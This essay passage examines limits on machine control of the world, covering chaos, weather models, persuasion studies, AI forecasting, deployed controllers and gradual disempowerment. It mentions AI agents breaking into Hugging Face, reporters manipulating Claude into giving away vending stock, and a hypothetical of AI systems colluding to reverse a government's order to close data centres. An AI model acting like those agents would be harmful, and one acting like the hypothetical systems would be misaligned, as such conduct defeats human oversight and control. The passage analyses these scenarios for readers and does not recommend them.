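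Her measurements may still be wrong by 0.001. That error doubles to 0.002 by the following week, when she measures again and corrects it, so the population stays within about 0.002 of the target for as long as she continues. If she left the flies alone, she couldn't forecast their number three months ahead.

Sensitivity to small pushes can even help a controller. In the 1980s, NASA sent the space probe ISEE-3 to a comet, although the probe had little fuel left. The combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun made its path so sensitive that small burns at the right times were enough.

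The method can hold a system only in states that the system already passes through, and the controller has to measure and adjust it often enough. Nobody can control the weather this way at present. The atmosphere can depart from a chosen state in an enormous number of ways at once, and people have far too few different responses to correct them all, which is the problem of requisite variety again. But people control much of the weather's effect on them with roofs, drains and reservoirs, and a machine could do the same.

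### Weather models that learn

The weather is a complex system in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, but forecasters model it in two ways. Physical models use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and water will move. Learned models are neural networks that find patterns in records of past weather, and they are now competitive with the physical ones.

In 2023, Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a forecasting model trained on 39 years of weather data. It beat the leading physical model on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures of accuracy and took less than a minute to make a ten-day forecast. A later system, GenCast, produces a range of possible forecasts with their probabilities. It beat the leading physical system of that kind on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs both physical systems, has also run its own learned model since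 February 2025.

The learned models still depend on physical models to help estimate the current weather, which they use as their starting point. They are also less reliable in unprecedented conditions. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the leading physical model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several learned models did. This fits Landgrebe and Smith's warning about training on the past, though the finding applies to particular models, not to every model that could be trained.

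It is less clear whether learned models could forecast much further ahead. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) used hindsight to adjust the starting conditions of GraphCast forecasts of past weather, and the forecasts then remained useful for more than 30 days, about twice the usual estimate of the limit. But real forecasters don't have hindsight, and Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) had found that another learned model, Pangu-Weather, fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Such a model could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

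### Power, tools and institutions

If human affairs are as unpredictable as the weather, greater intelligence may give a machine little extra control over them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue for a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, while control stays mainly with people and organisations.

Like Price, they set aside the question of what intelligence is and ask about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They argue that human power comes from tools and institutions. AI is another tool, so it should make the people who use it more powerful too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

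*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, objects that this is close to true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people with AI, whether or not the people contribute anything. After Deep Blue beat him at chess, Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams of a person and a computer, and argued for years that such teams were stronger than any computer alone. According to the reply, the human partner became useless around 2013.

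Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player can now do little better than defer to the computer because, they say, human thought is slow. They don't think most tasks are like chess. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their essay, Narayanan gives chess as an example of a computational limit, medical research as a limit of knowledge, and writing as an intrinsic limit. Thinking faster helps much less with the last two. For example, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster must still wait five years to learn how many patients survive five years after a treatment.

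Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can remove because the events themselves are partly random. For example, nobody can call more than half of fair coin tosses correctly in the long run. They think people are already near the limit at some tasks that are prominent in hopes and fears about AI. Their two testable predictions are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

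According to the reply, we can easily mistake a human limit for a limit of the task. Its example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where people's accuracy had stuck at about 40 per cent before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Companies have to redesign jobs, make products reliable and satisfy regulators. A machine that depended on adoption to gain control would gain it slowly, and people would have time to respond.

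This doesn't apply to a machine that takes control of things without permission. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. To deal with attackers, they rely on strengthening defences throughout society, which they call resilience. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need the company to adopt them.

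### Persuasion

If a machine could persuade people better than any human can, it could gain control through them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people that tested whether AI is more persuasive than expert humans. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford.

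In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with the shift among people who had chatted to an AI system about something neutral.

| Persuader | Shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
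| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching reduced the AI's lead but didn't eliminate it.

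The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up.

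In the fourth experiment, people talked to a canvasser or an AI system and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

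The results are awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because speed matters in persuasion by text, as it does in chess, and trained people lost because they were slow. But the experiments didn't quite test their prediction. Many donors are glad to give money to a children's charity, so doing so is hardly against their interests in the way that handing over a bank password is. The debaters also had no AI to help them during the conversations. With that help, they could have copied the AI's answers and been as persuasive as it was, though it would be odd to count that as a human achievement.

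To gain control through persuasion, the AI would also have to reach people who had not agreed to a 14-minute conversation, and reach them repeatedly, because the effects fade. Companies that run messaging services could make this difficult. But the AI would need to persuade only one person if that person could unlock a laboratory or approve a payment.

### Forecasting world events

The evidence on forecasting has also changed quickly. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) gave language models 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but were still well behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

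On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants forecast, for example, whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The newspaper also reports that a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions.

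Speed again seems to be part of the explanation. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) says that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. He works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, whose system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. But he compares the tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI is as good as people.

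Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects that Metaculus's professionals differ from Good Judgment's superforecasters, who work in teams. The company's *Not So Fast* complains that the institute's test included questions such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which are a poor measure of skill at forecasting new geopolitical crises. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable.

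A more important gap is in predicting the effects of possible actions, such as how a cut in police funding would affect crime. A controller needs these forecasts to choose its actions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute found AI systems significantly worse at such questions about a year earlier, and that experts think they still trail the best superforecasters.

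Parity with superforecasters is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, AI systems should catch up with them and then stop improving. The prediction would fail if AI systems pulled far ahead.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates how far AI could surpass people at forecasting. It uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. It then assumes that the best possible AI would improve on people by about as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before, such as computers' lead over chess champions. This gives scores between 56 and 85. If a betting market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that later happened, an AI in this range would on average have given it a chance of 54 to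 62 per cent.

The post's author admits that these are very rough guesses, and puts only a 70 per cent chance on AI going far beyond people. Even a gain of a few percentage points could matter. A casino can't forecast any spin of a roulette wheel, but an average advantage of 2.7 per cent gives it a reliable profit. A controller that made millions of decisions could benefit from a small advantage in the same way, as long as no single mistake was disastrous.

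### What machines control now

Automatic feedback devices have helped run chemical plants and aircraft for decades, but controllers that learn are newer. In 2018, Google announced that an AI system was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, and it reduced the energy used for cooling by about 30 per cent. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues trained a neural network to shape the extremely hot plasma in a Swiss fusion device by adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In the same year, a learning system ran a distillation column in a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days, a job that operators had done by hand.

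In each case, people chose the goal, installed the equipment and could take over. The plasma also lasted only a couple of seconds at a time.

Waymo's driverless taxis operate in a much less orderly environment. By January 2025, they had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company's researchers estimated that the taxis had about 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. But in December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of the taxis stopped and blocked the streets. Waymo had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm what to do. During the power cut, the staff received requests faster than they could answer them.

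Robots that handle objects do a narrower range of work. The American company Figure says its humanoid robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in 2025, but they were repeating one task in a place people had prepared for it. A factory without people would also need robots that could repair whatever broke, including one another.

AI systems can work for longest on software. In May 2026, Google said that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or records of the work, so nobody outside the company could tell how much the agents had copied from existing systems or how often people had stepped in. Kapoor and his colleagues still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents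 can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help.

Long tasks are harder when people interfere. In late 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it lost hundreds of dollars. Newer models might do better, but a machine that tried to control much of the world would face far more determined opponents than these reporters.

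Most of these failures look like engineering problems. Waymo can change when its cars ask for help, engineers can build better robot hands, and a company can forbid its shopkeeper to give things away. Landgrebe and Smith might reply that there will always be another situation nobody foresaw, but human drivers and shopkeepers face such situations too.

Some limits in principle would apply to every controller, however skilled. Two examples are the growth of errors in a chaotic system and the speed of light. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth, human or machine, could steer a rover away from a sudden rockfall there. Conflict also limits control. If a farmer and a fisherman want a river at different levels, they can't both succeed, however capable they are. This limit may matter most for a machine trying to take control of the world against the wishes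 of people and other machines. None of these limits prevents a machine from controlling more than people do.

### Control that people hand over

People would not resist a machine they had chosen to put in charge. The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland accepts Landgrebe and Smith's argument that machines will never have general intelligence, but he rejects their conclusion that machines will never rule the world. He questions whether ruling the world requires general intelligence, and suggests that the politicians of recent years give reason to doubt it. He uses "rule" loosely and expects no robot uprising. His main concern is that people lose skills they stop practising and come to depend on the machines that replaced those skills.

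One of his examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which sailed from Bermuda to Boston in 1995. Soon after it left, its satellite navigation system lost the signal from its antenna, and the ship drifted off course. The crew trusted the equipment so completely that they sailed on for more than 30 hours without noticing. An officer failed to see a buoy that the ship should have passed and didn't report that he had missed it. The ship ran aground on a sandbank.

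The crew of the Royal Majesty had stopped controlling the ship's course, but the autopilot wasn't controlling it either, because its corrections were based on a wrong position. Fjelland's argument shows that people can lose control to machines that understand very little, but not that the machines gain that control.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how something similar might happen to a whole society. Unlike Fjelland, they assume that AI will become better than people at almost all work. Their scenario doesn't require a sudden leap in ability or any AI system that seeks power.

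Their argument starts from the observation that economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't work without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Anyone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money and customers have earned some too.

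If AI systems did the work more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. As wages shrank, people would have less influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needed. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would weaken the usual remedies just when people needed them. Even if everyone involved saw the problem, any firm or country that held back alone would fall behind.

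Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but no longer decide much. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI companies outbid them.

The argument depends on several conditions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while machines still needed people to repair them, for instance, workers would keep some of their bargaining power. Governments could also tax AI companies and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to become harder as citizens lose influence, but a country that acted early might avoid the problem. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would give people more time to respond, but that wouldn't help if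 they used the time to hand over more control.

If this happened, it would be hard to say who was in control. The owners of the AI companies might be, if they could still change what their systems did. But Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely, and an owner who slowed them down might lose everything to a competitor. Perhaps one AI system or a group of them would be in control, or perhaps nobody would, and the economy would drift like the Royal Majesty, with every part doing its job and nobody choosing the result.

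We could find out who controls an outcome by looking at what happens when somebody tries to change it. Suppose a government ordered half the data centres to close. If they closed and stayed closed, the government would still have some control. If AI systems worked together to get the order reversed, and did the same whenever anyone tried again, they would control the outcome in the sense that a thermostat controls a room's temperature. If the order failed only because companies moved their data centres abroad, each for its own reasons, people would have lost control of the outcome, but no machine would have gained it.

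The same question arises on a smaller scale whenever people hand over a job. A city that lets software run its water supply is still in control if its engineers can notice a bad decision, switch the software off and run the pumps themselves. If they have forgotten how to run the pumps, switching the software off will leave the city without water.
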